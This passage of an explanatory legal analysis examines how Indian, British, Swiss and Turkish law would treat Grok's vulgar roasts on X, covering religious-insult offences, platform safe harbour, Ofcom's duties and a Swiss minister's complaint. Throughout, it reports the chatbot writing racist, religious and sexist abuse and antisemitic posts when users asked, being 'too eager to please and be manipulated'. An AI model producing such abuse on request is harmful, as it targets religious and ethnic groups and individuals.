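| 196 | Promoting enmity or hatred between groups, for example over religion or race | An intention to promote enmity or disorder, which courts have read into the offence | Three years |
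| 299 | Insulting the religion or religious beliefs of a class of citizens | A deliberate and malicious intention to outrage their religious feelings | Three years |
| 302 | Words, sounds, gestures or objects directed at a person | A deliberate intention to wound that person's religious feelings | One year |

Section 299 is the closest fit. It covers beliefs as well as believers, whereas X's rule on hateful conduct protects only people. A crude joke about a Hindu god could therefore fall within Section 299 even if it attacked no Hindus. But the offence is narrower than X's rule in the state of mind it requires, so an insult made carelessly, or only to get a laugh, is not enough.

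Section 196 concerns relations between communities. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that the older version did not cover offending one group without reference to another. A post that abuses Islam and mentions no other group might therefore fall outside Section 196. A prosecutor would have a better case if a user had Grok abuse Muslims on behalf of Hindus, or the reverse.

Section 302 is a poor fit for a post on X because it covers words spoken in a person's hearing and gestures or objects placed in their sight. Its drafters evidently had confrontations in mind. A prosecutor might argue that a reply under a believer's own post places an object in that person's sight, but this stretches the wording, and section 299 already mentions electronic means.

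### Safe harbour, blocking and the IT Rules

The safe harbour in Section 79 of the IT Act protects an intermediary, a company that carries or hosts other people's information, from liability for that information. The intermediary must not have written or altered the content, and it must follow the IT Rules. It can lose the protection if it leaves unlawful material up after a court or the government has told it to take the material down.

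Section 69A lets the government order a platform to block material in India for reasons that include national security, relations with other countries and public order. Insulting religion isn't one of the permitted reasons, so officials would have to argue that the posts threatened public order. That would be easier to argue if crowds had gathered over a screenshot than if the posts had been deleted and hardly anyone in India had seen them.

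X argued in the Karnataka High Court that the government must use section 69A to block a post, and can't get the same result by threatening X's safe harbour under section 79. The choice of section matters because section 69A requires a set procedure and allows blocking only for listed reasons. The court rejected X's argument in September 2025.

The IT Rules cover written posts. They require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting several kinds of material, including anything "racially or ethnically objectionable". If Sky News described Grok's posts accurately, they probably fit that phrase. According to Live Law's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), the duties the ministry invoked in January included the general duties to prevent and remove unlawful content.

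The government amended these rules in February 2026, shortly before the vulgar roasts. The main change for AI was a duty to label synthetic material, defined as audio, images and video only. Sinha's January account of the scheme describes a visible disclosure on "any visual output". X therefore had no new duty to label a purely written insult by Grok, though few readers could have mistaken a post by @grok for a person's work.

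Another change, which does affect text, cut the deadline for platforms to take material down to three hours, from 36. The deadline runs from an order by a court or the government, so a complaint from an offended reader or a British broadcaster would not have triggered it.

### The user, xAI and X

Suppose a user in Lucknow tags Grok under a mosque's Eid greeting on X and asks for something vulgar about Islam, and Grok posts a reply that includes a racial slur. Three parties contributed to the insult, and Indian law treats them differently.

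The user is the easiest to accuse, because a person can have the malicious intention that section 299 requires. The user's choice of a mosque's post would be evidence of that intention, as would earlier posts about Muslims. The user might answer that they wanted a rude joke about fasting and that Grok added the slur on its own. A court would need to see the exact request, which officials found missing from some of Grok's replies in 2025. It would also have to decide whether someone who asks a chatbot for an insult has made that insult. It could treat Grok as the user's tool, although the section's drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

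Indians who complain about AI-generated material often start with the account that posted it. In January 2026, the administrators of the Jagannath temple in Puri complained to the police about an account that had circulated AI-generated pictures and videos of the deity, according to Devdiscourse's *AI videos of Lord Jagannath surface, police complaint filed* (2026). Free Press Journal's *‘Should Not Be Tolerated’* reports that, during the scandal over sexualised images, a Supreme Court lawyer advised victims that a screenshot and a link to the profile of the user who had prompted the image were enough for a complaint.

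xAI would be much harder to prosecute under section 299. The company knew that Grok could produce hate speech, because it had apologised for exactly that in July 2025. But knowing that a product may insult Muslims is not the same as deliberately and maliciously setting out to outrage them. A prosecutor would need something like an internal message showing that somebody at xAI wanted such posts, and would have to pursue a company based in the United States.

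In January, the ministry avoided the question of whether xAI was separately responsible. It wrote only to X and described Grok as "developed by you", although xAI had made it. This was legally imprecise but practical, since X has a compliance officer in India who has to answer such letters.

X could claim safe harbour by arguing that @grok is just another account, much as Fernández described it to British MPs in April. The argument is weak because safe harbour is meant for platforms that can't read everything millions of strangers write, while Grok's replies come from a single account run by X's sister company.

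The ministry's letter, however, gives some support to X's position. Officials threatened to remove X's safe harbour over Grok, which implies that X had it. X would not have had that protection if Grok's posts counted as its own speech. The officials may not have considered this, since Sinha notes that the ministry makes the threat often.

Even if X lost safe harbour, a prosecutor would have to prove the offence of insulting a religion, including intent, to convict it. A conviction is a smaller risk for X than government orders, which can require it to remove posts, explain its safeguards and change Grok.

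A company's local staff can still end up in a criminal case. In July 2026, police in Hyderabad registered a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a police investigation, over allegedly AI-made videos of Modi. The FIR named several users and the head of Meta in India ("FIR filed against Meta India head over morphed PM Modi videos," The Week, 2026). An FIR is only an accusation, but the prospect of being named in one would give an executive in Delhi a strong reason to take down whatever the police object to.

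### The Delhi order of September 2026

One person's complaint about a human user's posts can lead to a police investigation. On 17 September 2026, a Delhi magistrate, Mridul Gupta, ordered the police to register an FIR against Karishma Aziz, a journalist, over posts on X from February to April 2025. A lawyer, Amita Sachdeva, had complained that the posts mocked a Hindu saint, Hindu historical figures and Modi. Prokerala's *Delhi court orders FIR against journalist Karishma Aziz over alleged posts* (2026) reports that Sachdeva invoked sections 196, 299 and 353, the last of which covers statements likely to cause public mischief.

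The police had advised the court against treating the posts as criminal. They said the posts were obscene and targeted Hinduism, but were commentary, criticism and satire, and they had found no deliberate attempt to stir up conflict between communities. Gupta ordered the FIR anyway. According to Jha's *Delhi court orders FIR against Karishma Aziz over derogatory remarks*, he held that a magistrate need not decide at this stage whether the posts were protected satire or a crime. He left that question to the investigation and expressed no opinion on it.

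On that approach, a complaint about the user in Lucknow could well have led to an FIR, since the complainant would not have had to prove malice first. The complainant would still have needed evidence, and no record of Grok's posts like the one Sachdeva gave the court is public. She submitted screenshots, transcripts and links to a series of posts, and the court stressed that her complaint concerned more than a single statement.

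In Aziz's case, the court wanted the police to establish who had written the posts and operated the account. With Grok, they would have had to consider both the person who typed the request and the company whose software wrote the reply.

Such complaints don't always succeed. Sachdeva also sought an FIR against a Delhi gallery for exhibiting M.F. Husain's paintings of Hindu deities. The Delhi High Court recorded that a trial court refused to order one but issued notice to the accused on her complaint. Verdictum's *No Direct Impact On Complainant* reports that the High Court then dismissed her petition, rejecting her argument that hurt to millions of believers made an FIR mandatory.

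But she had won an earlier case against the journalist Rana Ayyub, in which a court ordered an FIR over posts that were several years old (Newslaundry, 2025). In April 2026, the High Court called some of Ayyub's posts "highly derogatory" and "communal", according to Newslaundry's *‘Highly derogatory, communal’* (2026). Someone who asked Grok for abuse in March might therefore still face a case months later, even if the posts had been deleted, if a complainant had kept a copy.

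In another case in 2026, a Delhi court asked the police for a report on a plea for an FIR against Swatantra Bhardwaj, a right-wing influencer, over posts about Islam, Muslims and Muslim women, according to Jha's *Delhi court seeks police report on plea for FIR against Swatantra Bhardwaj*. The court had not yet ordered an FIR. The police had also reported to the court before it decided Aziz's case, so the lack of an order alone doesn't show unequal treatment.

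### The free-speech objection

Supporters of these laws can point to India's history of violence between religious communities, in which rumours and insults have played a part. The requirement of malicious intent is supposed to protect people who cause offence without malice. In 1957, the Supreme Court upheld the older version of section 299, reasoning that it punished only aggravated insults made deliberately and with malice.

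Aziz's case shows how limited that protection can be. The police found no evidence that she deliberately tried to cause disharmony, but she still faces an investigation and may have to pay lawyers and hand over devices. Even if the police eventually drop the case, other people who want to mock a saint or a politician will have seen that they could be investigated too.

Blocking orders have a similar effect and work much faster. In NPR's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026), Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, calls the three-hour deadline the most aggressive in the world and puts a user's chance of getting a court to intervene in that time at "0.00%". NPR cites Prateek Sharma, who runs a satirical account on X, as an example. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes users' complaints that X tells them only that the ministry has made a legal demand.

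The authorities have been quick to act when the target is the prime minister. In July 2026, the Delhi police asked X to remove abusive posts about Modi and other holders of constitutional office, according to Hindustan Times' *'Abusive language for Modi'* (2026). No comparable request about Grok's abuse of Hinduism and Islam is known. This one comparison doesn't prove much, since the abuse of Modi was still online and the police had complaints about it. Still, critics have some reason to fear that officials with the power to control Grok's insults would also use it to control what Grok says about politics. In 2024, after Google's Gemini called Modi a fascist, a junior IT minister said it had broken Indian law.

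The objection has less force against a rule that would stop Grok from writing racist abuse. A user who can't get a slur from Grok can still criticise Islam or Hinduism in their own words, and nobody has to face the police. But if X feared an FIR against its staff, it might make Grok refuse anything awkward about religion, including a serious question about caste or a historical ruler. A narrow rule against demeaning people for their religion or race would do less damage than section 299, which also covers insults to beliefs.

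More openness about government demands would help users and courts tell the two kinds of restriction apart. In August 2026, Musk announced that X would show which government had asked for a restriction and why. A senior IT ministry official responded that X would have to comply with Indian law (The New Indian Express, *X will have to comply with Indian law*, 2026). India's blocking rules require requests under section 69A to be kept confidential, so X may not be able to disclose them as Musk promised.

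## Reactions and the law in Britain, Switzerland and Turkey

On 8 March, the day Sky News published its analysis, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called Grok's posts "sickening and irresponsible", though its spokesperson may have meant only the football posts. In the same statement, quoted by Harris, the spokesperson said chatbots that let users share content "must prevent illegal content including hatred and abusive material".

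A post isn't illegal in Britain merely because it is hateful or abusive. The spokesperson did not say that Grok had broken any law. The department promised to "continue to act decisively" but announced no action.

Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, knew about the posts by that Sunday, according to Harris. Goal, a football website, reported that Ofcom would take enforcement action if required. Ofcom doesn't appear to have opened a separate investigation. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists no step by Ofcom against X between 17 February and 15 May.

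Ofcom was already investigating X over Grok's sexualised images. It announced that its researchers would test X and Grok during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, so they may have been using Grok on X while the vulgar roasts were spreading. If so, Ofcom could have copies of posts that X later deleted, but it has published nothing to suggest this.

None of the British reports discussed here quotes a Hindu or Muslim organisation about the posts. Two months later, Tell MAMA, a group that records anti-Muslim incidents in Britain, commented on hate on X but did not mention Grok. Other groups may have issued statements that these reports did not cover.

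### Which of Grok's replies the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. *What is the Online Safety Act?* (2023), a guide by the law firm Bristows, describes the Act's duties as focusing on "proportionate systems and processes" to curb illegal content and content harmful to children. A platform such as X must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content. It must take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the most serious kinds, including racial and religious hatred, and must remove illegal posts swiftly once it knows about them.

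Ofcom judges those systems rather than individual posts, so it could not have ordered X to delete Grok's posts about Islam and Hinduism. One illegal reply would not prove that X had broken the Act, but evidence that Grok wrote illegal abuse for almost anyone who asked would be much more damaging, because it would suggest that X had no working system to prevent it.

The Act also applies differently to the same insult depending on where Grok writes it. Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (3 February 2026) that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can't share its output with each other, it searches no websites, and it cannot produce pornography. If someone asks the Grok app for racist abuse and reads the answer alone, the duties on illegal content don't apply unless Grok searched the web. If the same person tags @grok on X, the duties generally do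 apply because other users can read the reply. Ofcom was therefore investigating X but not xAI, although xAI trains the model.

X might dispute even that, because the duties cover content from users, and the Act counts a bot as a user only if the platform's owner does not control it. Grok's reply account belongs to X's sister company, so X could argue that the account is not a user. But the Act also covers content that a user makes with an automated tool, which is a fair description of tagging Grok. Ofcom evidently thinks the Act can apply, since it opened its investigation over images people had made with the same account.

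The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site in Britain. It said in February that the legal threshold for this is high and that it was unlikely to make such requests routinely.

### Insulting a religion and stirring up hatred

Whether a post about religion is illegal depends mainly on the criminal law, and Britain has largely given up punishing insults to religion as such. According to Humanists UK's *Blasphemy laws*, blasphemy ceased to be a crime in England and Wales in 2008 and in Scotland in 2024. England and Wales instead have offences of stirring up hatred against people, in the Public Order Act 1986. The racial offences are older. Parliament added the religious ones through the *Racial and Religious Hatred Act 2006* and made them much harder to commit:

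| | Racial hatred | Religious hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the hatred targets | People defined by colour, race, nationality, or ethnic or national origins | People defined by religious belief or lack of it |
| Kind of words | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Threatening only |
| Intention | Intended to stir up hatred, or likely to do so in the circumstances | Intended to stir up hatred |
| Special protection for free expression | None | Section 29J |

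Section 29J protects "antipathy, dislike, ridicule, insult or abuse" of religions, and of their followers' beliefs and practices. It applies only to its own part of the Act, headed *Hatred against persons on religious grounds or grounds of sexual orientation*, so it is no defence to a charge of stirring up racial hatred.

If Grok posted an obscene joke about a Hindu god, section 29J would protect it, even though many Hindus would find it vile. If Grok added that everyone who worships the god is an idiot, that would be abuse of people, which section 29J doesn't clearly protect. The post still wouldn't amount to stirring up religious hatred, because it contains no threat.

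The racial offence would become relevant if Grok used a slur for South Asians and described them as dirty by birth. Abusive words are enough for that offence, and a prosecutor need not prove an intention to stir up hatred if hatred was likely to result. A post urging readers to burn down a mosque would be threatening enough for the religious offence, but that offence also requires that somebody intended to stir up hatred against Muslims.

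Some of the posts may therefore have been illegal in Britain if by "racist vitriol" Harris meant abuse of an ethnic group, but they may have been lawful if he meant crude hostility to Islam and Hinduism. British courts have treated Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups, but not Muslims, so an abusive post about Jews can meet the racial test even when the same words about Muslims would not.

Racist abuse would not be enough on its own, because the post must also be intended or likely to stir up hatred. Many of Grok's replies reach hardly anyone, and a court might doubt that such a post would stir up hatred. The same post under a viral video of a street fight would be more likely to do so.

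Ali (2020), in *The Racial and Religious Hatred Act 2006 and the Freedom*, argues that section 29J makes prosecution for religious hatred "virtually impossible". The section protects expressions of antipathy, a synonym for hatred, so on this view Parliament banned hatred and then permitted people to express it. This seems to go too far, because the section covers antipathy towards religions, beliefs and practices, while the offence concerns hatred of people. But a speaker who wants to demean Muslims can easily express contempt for what Muslims do instead, and the requirements of threat and intention are hard to meet even without section 29J. Brown, in *The Politics Behind the Introduction of Stirring Up Religious Hatred Offences*, also questions the real function of these offences, both originally and now.

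Other laws could apply to a post that didn't stir up hatred. Index on Censorship's *Free Speech and the Law Hate Speech* (2020) covers the public order offences of causing harassment, alarm or distress, which carry heavier penalties when the motive is racial or religious. A user who tagged Grok under a Hindu family's wedding photographs would be at greater risk of such a charge than one who did it in an empty thread. The Communications Act 2003 also makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this covered racist language in phone messages left for an MP.

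These offences don't always depend on race or religion, and football fans have been prosecuted for chants about Hillsborough. Grok's argument that its Hillsborough post was not hate speech under British law left out that such offences can apply without a racial or religious element.

### Whose intention counts

The offence of stirring up religious hatred requires intention, and a chatbot has none that a court could recognise. Section 192 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which sets out how a platform should decide whether a post is illegal, has a rule for this.

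The platform must use all the relevant information reasonably available to it. It must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. This is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, so X may have to remove posts for which no one would be convicted.

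When a bot posts something, the platform must consider the conduct or mental state of the person who controls the bot or, if it doesn't know who that is, the person it may assume does. The rule works well for a man who runs 500 automated accounts that all post the same threat, since he chose the threat. It works less well for Grok, because the user picks the target and the tone, xAI trains the model and writes its standing instructions, and X displays the result.

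If the user counts as controlling Grok, the request is the best evidence of the user's intent. Asking for something to turn a town against its Muslims shows an intention to stir up hatred, while asking for a rude joke about fasting does not, even if Grok gives both users the same threatening reply. X can see the request, the rest of the thread and the user's earlier posts, so it is much better placed to judge intent than someone with a cropped screenshot.

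If xAI counts as the controller, the religious offence would almost never apply, because the company presumably doesn't intend to stir up hatred of Hindus. The racial hatred offence would be a more serious problem, because it can apply without intent if the material is likely to stir up hatred. Publishers of written material have a defence if they didn't know what it contained and had no reason to suspect that it was abusive. xAI could truthfully say that no employee had read the reply, but it would struggle to meet the second condition because it had apologised for Grok's hate speech in July 2025.

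Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also treats whoever makes a content-generating tool available on a service as having control over what the tool generates. By that rule the company would control Grok's output, but the section is for identifying who provides a service, not for judging intentions. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), a manual for platforms now in its third version, has a long chapter on threats, abuse and harassment, including hate. No public ruling by Ofcom or a court appears to have settled who controls Grok under section 192.

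### Ofcom and hate on X

In December 2025, Ofcom began checking how the biggest social networks handled reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. On 15 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted several commitments from X. The company would review reports from Britain within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% within 48 hours. It would also consult experts about its reporting system and send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year.

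Under these targets, X promised only to "review and assess" what people reported, and a reviewer can decide to leave a post up. Good Law Project, a British campaign group that had complained to Ofcom about X, presented the targets as deadlines for removing posts. They cover only reports made through X's special tool for illegal content in Britain, so they would not apply to an insult from Grok that nobody reported. X can also take longer than 48 hours over as many as 15% of these reports.

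Iman Atta, the director of Tell MAMA, cautiously welcomed the commitments but said the test was what X delivered. Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust said X was failing to tackle "open racism". Ofcom named eight organisations that had given it evidence. They included groups specialising in antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred, but no Hindu organisation. If Grok's abuse of Hinduism was part of a wider problem on X, Ofcom may have been less likely to hear about it.

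X sent Ofcom its first figures that autumn, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), published on 14 October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had met its targets for reviewing reports, but that Ofcom still had serious concerns about illegal hate. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* describes the remaining concern as how effectively X takes down illegal content.

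The investigation into X also entered a new phase that day. Ofcom dropped the question of age checks for pornography after X changed its system, but it is still investigating illegal content and how X handles complaints. It now has to decide whether X met its duties. If it thinks X did not, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before reaching a final one.

The posts about Islam and Hinduism don't seem to have been part of Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom's statement in May does not mention them, and neither do these reports of the October update. The remaining questions are broad enough to include racist text, but the investigation began with sexualised images, and Ofcom has not announced that it covers anything Grok wrote about religion.

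### Karin Keller-Sutter's complaint

Swiss prosecutors have a more direct chance to decide who is responsible when a user requests an insult and Grok writes it. On 10 March, a user got Grok to write a sexist roast of Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister. The user had deleted the request and the post by 12 March, Reuters reported, and described the episode to the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* as a "harmless technical exercise".

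Keller-Sutter filed her complaint for defamation and insult with the public prosecutor in Bern on 20 March. According to The Next Web, it was against persons unknown because the user was identifiable only by a screen name. By mid-April, Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* was describing the user as a Swiss pensioner.

The Next Web reports that Grok published the post on Keller-Sutter's feed, while Swissinfo reports that the pensioner shared the text on X himself after Grok had produced it. The difference could matter in court, because X's own corporate group would have published the insult in the first case, while in the second the pensioner would have published it and X would only have hosted it.

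Her spokesperson asked prosecutors to look beyond the user and examine whether those responsible at X had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that people could use it to commit crimes, or had violated their duty of care. Under Swiss law, someone responsible for publishing who fails to prevent an illegal publication can face up to three years in prison if the failure was intentional, but only a fine if it was careless.

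It would be difficult to show that anyone at X deliberately let this post through, because Grok posts replies faster than staff could read them. Carelessness is easier to argue, since the British government had condemned vulgar roasts two days earlier and X had told members of Parliament the day before that engineers were investigating.

But Swiss law generally holds the publisher responsible only when the author is unknown or can't be tried in Switzerland, and reporters had found the pensioner within weeks. World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reported that a professor at the University of St. Gallen thought the user who wrote the prompt was most likely to be prosecuted. It also noted the lack of clear case law. X's lawyers would presumably agree with the professor, but the pensioner could reply that he asked for an insult and Grok wrote it.

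The offence also depends on what the post said. In Swiss law, defamation means accusing someone of dishonourable conduct, and slander means doing so while knowing that the accusation is false. Crude names alone may not amount to such an accusation. If they don't, the lesser offence of insult would fit best, and the prison sentence of up to three years that The Next Web mentions for slander would not apply.

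Earlier American cases over chatbots are of limited help because they concerned invented facts. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its AI falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case over claims ChatGPT made up about a radio host. Grok wrote about Keller-Sutter as the user had asked, and no one has reported that it invented anything about her by mistake.

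The Bern prosecutor's office later confirmed that it had opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. Keller-Sutter first spoke publicly about the complaint a week after the news broke. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for ‘decency’ against Grok* quotes her as calling the case "of criminal relevance". As of early December 2026, there were no known reports of a charge, a dismissal or a decision about X's own liability.

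A Hindu or Muslim in Switzerland could not have brought the same complaint over the posts about religion, because these offences protect the honour of particular people. Prosecutors would have had to use other articles of the criminal code, which punish malicious public mockery of religious beliefs and the denigration of people for their race, ethnicity or religion. The article on mockery goes further than English law, since it can cover an attack on a belief.

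### A minister's honour and free speech

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, a US think tank at Vanderbilt University, told Swissinfo that free speech also protects "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements. He considers this especially important for speech about politicians, but accepts that protection under Swiss law would depend on the details of the message. He sees the complaint as part of a wider trend of democracies calling for tighter AI regulation.

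Keller-Sutter's spokesperson told Politico that the post was the "pure denigration of a woman" and not part of political debate. Swissinfo quotes Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, a Swiss organisation that studies online hate, who welcomed the complaint as a signal that digital abuse must be taken seriously. She said that victims sometimes withdraw from public life. A German study found that nearly one in four politically engaged women who had suffered such abuse had considered giving up political work.

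Both arguments have some force, but Calvet-Bademunt's seems weaker for this post than for political speech in general, because Grok can refuse to write sexual insults without restricting debate about Swiss finance policy. His concern is stronger in the pensioner's case. A criminal case against a private citizen who deleted a post within two days could make other people nervous about mocking ministers. Pursuing the company instead would avoid much of that effect, although it might make Grok too cautious about politicians.

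Opponents can also point out that in 2025 Keller-Sutter praised a speech in Munich in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European governments for policing online comments. Her ministry says she praised only part of it.

Americans are less permissive about chatbots than American law might suggest. In the think tank's 2025 survey, which Swissinfo cites, about 60% of Americans thought free speech should cover statements that insult minorities, but fewer than half thought AI models should be able to produce content that offends their religion. Many people who would defend a neighbour's right to mock their faith apparently don't want a company's software to do it. That is reasonable, since a limit on Grok doesn't restrict what the neighbour can say.

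### Turkey's order of July 2025

On 9 July 2025, eight months before the vulgar roasts, a Turkish court announced that it was blocking a series of Grok's posts on X that it said had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and Islamic religious values. *Grok under fire for posts praising Hitler, insulting Islam* (2025), an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, does not quote the posts or give their number.

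Dawn reported that Turkey blocked particular posts, and Calvet-Bademunt told Swissinfo that the country had "partially blocked access" to the chatbot, though people sometimes describe this as a ban on Grok. Turkey had a quicker remedy than Britain because its court acted directly against the posts, but neither the court's order nor X's deletions in March 2026 required a change to the model.

The order also grouped insults to the president with insults to Islam. Turkish law punishes the first with up to four years in prison and the second with up to one year if the insult could disturb public peace. Without seeing the posts, outsiders can't tell how much of the order concerned religion. A government that wanted to suppress jokes about its leader would find it useful to include some about Islam, because fewer Turks would defend those. But some of the posts may equally have been crude attacks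 on Muslims that many other countries would find objectionable.

The order came in the week of Grok's antisemitic posts. Musk explained those posts by writing that a user had been looking for a controversial statement "and obviously got it", and that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated". He added that xAI was dealing with the problem. His explanation fits the March 2026 posts equally well.

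After the same week's posts, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's insults to Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The Commission had already opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, but over the sexualised images.

### Pakistan and other Muslim-majority countries in March 2026

None of the reports discussed here mentions Turkey, Pakistan, any other Muslim-majority country, or any Muslim or Hindu organisation abroad reacting to the March posts. This is weak evidence that none did, because most of the coverage is in English and could have missed a statement in Urdu, Arabic or Turkish.

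Pakistan would have been likely to object, since it has severe blasphemy laws and blocked Wikipedia for several days in 2023 over material it considered blasphemous. Dawn used the words "insulting Islam" in a headline about Grok in July 2025. But officials who relied on the Reuters story that ARY News carried in March 2026 would not have known that Islam was a target.

Governments and Muslim groups did respond to Grok's sexualised images, which they could see for themselves. Malaysia said in January that it intended to take legal action against X. The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), the largest Muslim civil rights organisation in the United States, demanded that Musk stop Grok from producing sexual images of women, including prominent Muslim women. In the same statement, CAIR alleged that Grok's creators had "clearly trained" it to rely on sources hostile to Islam.

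CAIR offered no evidence for this, and xAI has not disclosed enough about its training data for outsiders to check. Sources hostile to Islam could help explain why Grok insulted the religion when users asked for vulgarity, but they would not explain why it also insulted Hinduism unless the data contained plenty of abuse of Hindus as well.
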